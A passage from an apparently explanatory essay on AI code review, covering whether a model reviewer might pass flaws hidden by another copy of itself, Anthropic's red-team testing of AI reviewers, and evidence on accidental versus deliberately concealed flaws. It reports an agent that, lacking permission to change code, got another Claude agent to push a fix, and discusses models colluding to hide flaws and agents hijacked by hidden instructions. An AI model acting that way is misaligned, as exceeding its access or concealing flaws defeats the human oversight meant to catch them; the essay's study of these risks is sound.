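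The more serious worry is that the reviewer might be dishonest. If a model would hide flaws as an author, another copy of it might pass them as a reviewer. The closest human case is xz, where Jia Tan came to manage the releases and receive the bug reports. Using another company's model makes this less likely, but it requires a second contract and doesn't remove the shared blind spots already described.

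Clinton writes that before Anthropic relies on a new AI reviewer, the reviewer posts comments for a person to approve, and staff try to get malicious changes past it. He does not give a catch rate. Tests like these show what a reviewer reports when people have planted the flaw, but it might report differently when another copy of the same model wrote the flaw.

Clinton also describes an incident that shows why instructions alone are not enough to keep author and reviewer separate. After a model upgrade, an agent that could investigate faults but not change code contacted another Claude agent on its own initiative and asked it to push the fix. A human review step caught this. The agent was trying to repair something, and nothing in the account suggests deception. Clinton concluded that limits should apply to what an agent can reach and do, whatever its instructions.

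### Honest errors and deliberate concealment

Almost all the evidence about AI-written code concerns accidental errors. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026), 44 professional developers did security-related programming tasks with and without GitHub's Copilot. They knew security would count, but none produced a fully secure solution with or without it. *From Preventive to Reactive* cites an earlier experiment in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one and were more likely to believe it was secure. The surveys, the GitHub records and the data from 718 firms also describe ordinary work.

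The human record carries over fairly well for flaws of this kind. Code that frees memory too early is equally hard to spot whether a person or a model wrote it, so the catch rates for accidental bugs in Linux, broken down by type, are a reasonable starting point. They mainly need correcting for how much time reviewers have and for the types of bugs that models tend to produce.

Intent may be the difference that most favours the reviewer. The contest entrants, the Minnesota researchers and Jia Tan all meant to mislead their reviewers, whereas most AI-written code presumably comes from models that are trying to do what they were asked. Anthropic writes of rare misalignment in today's models, meaning behaviour at odds with what their developers intended, and worries that it could compound as models build their successors. Misalignment in this sense covers much more than hiding flaws in code.

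Intent can also come from outside the model. The threats that Clinton's team designs against include an agent that an attacker has compromised or that has followed hidden instructions in something it read. In both cases the real attacker is a person who can use the model's skill, speed and reputation. The human record applies to that person's motives, even if it doesn't apply to their methods.

Evidence about deliberate concealment by an AI author is thin. A few small studies have looked at programmers who work with tampered or deliberately deceptive assistants. In the tests with planted flaws above, people chose the flaws, and those in the compiled programs were relatively obvious. These tests measure how well models detect known kinds of trick, but they provide little information about what a capable model could hide if it tried.

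Anyone estimating how often reviewers catch vulnerabilities deliberately hidden by an AI has to start from the catch rate for those hidden by people and adjust it. The rate is probably lower for a person reviewing alone, since the AI can choose the type of flaw and the reviewer has less time for each line. For a reviewer with good AI tools, the rate could be higher or lower, because the tools find many flaws that people miss but may share the AI author's blind spots.
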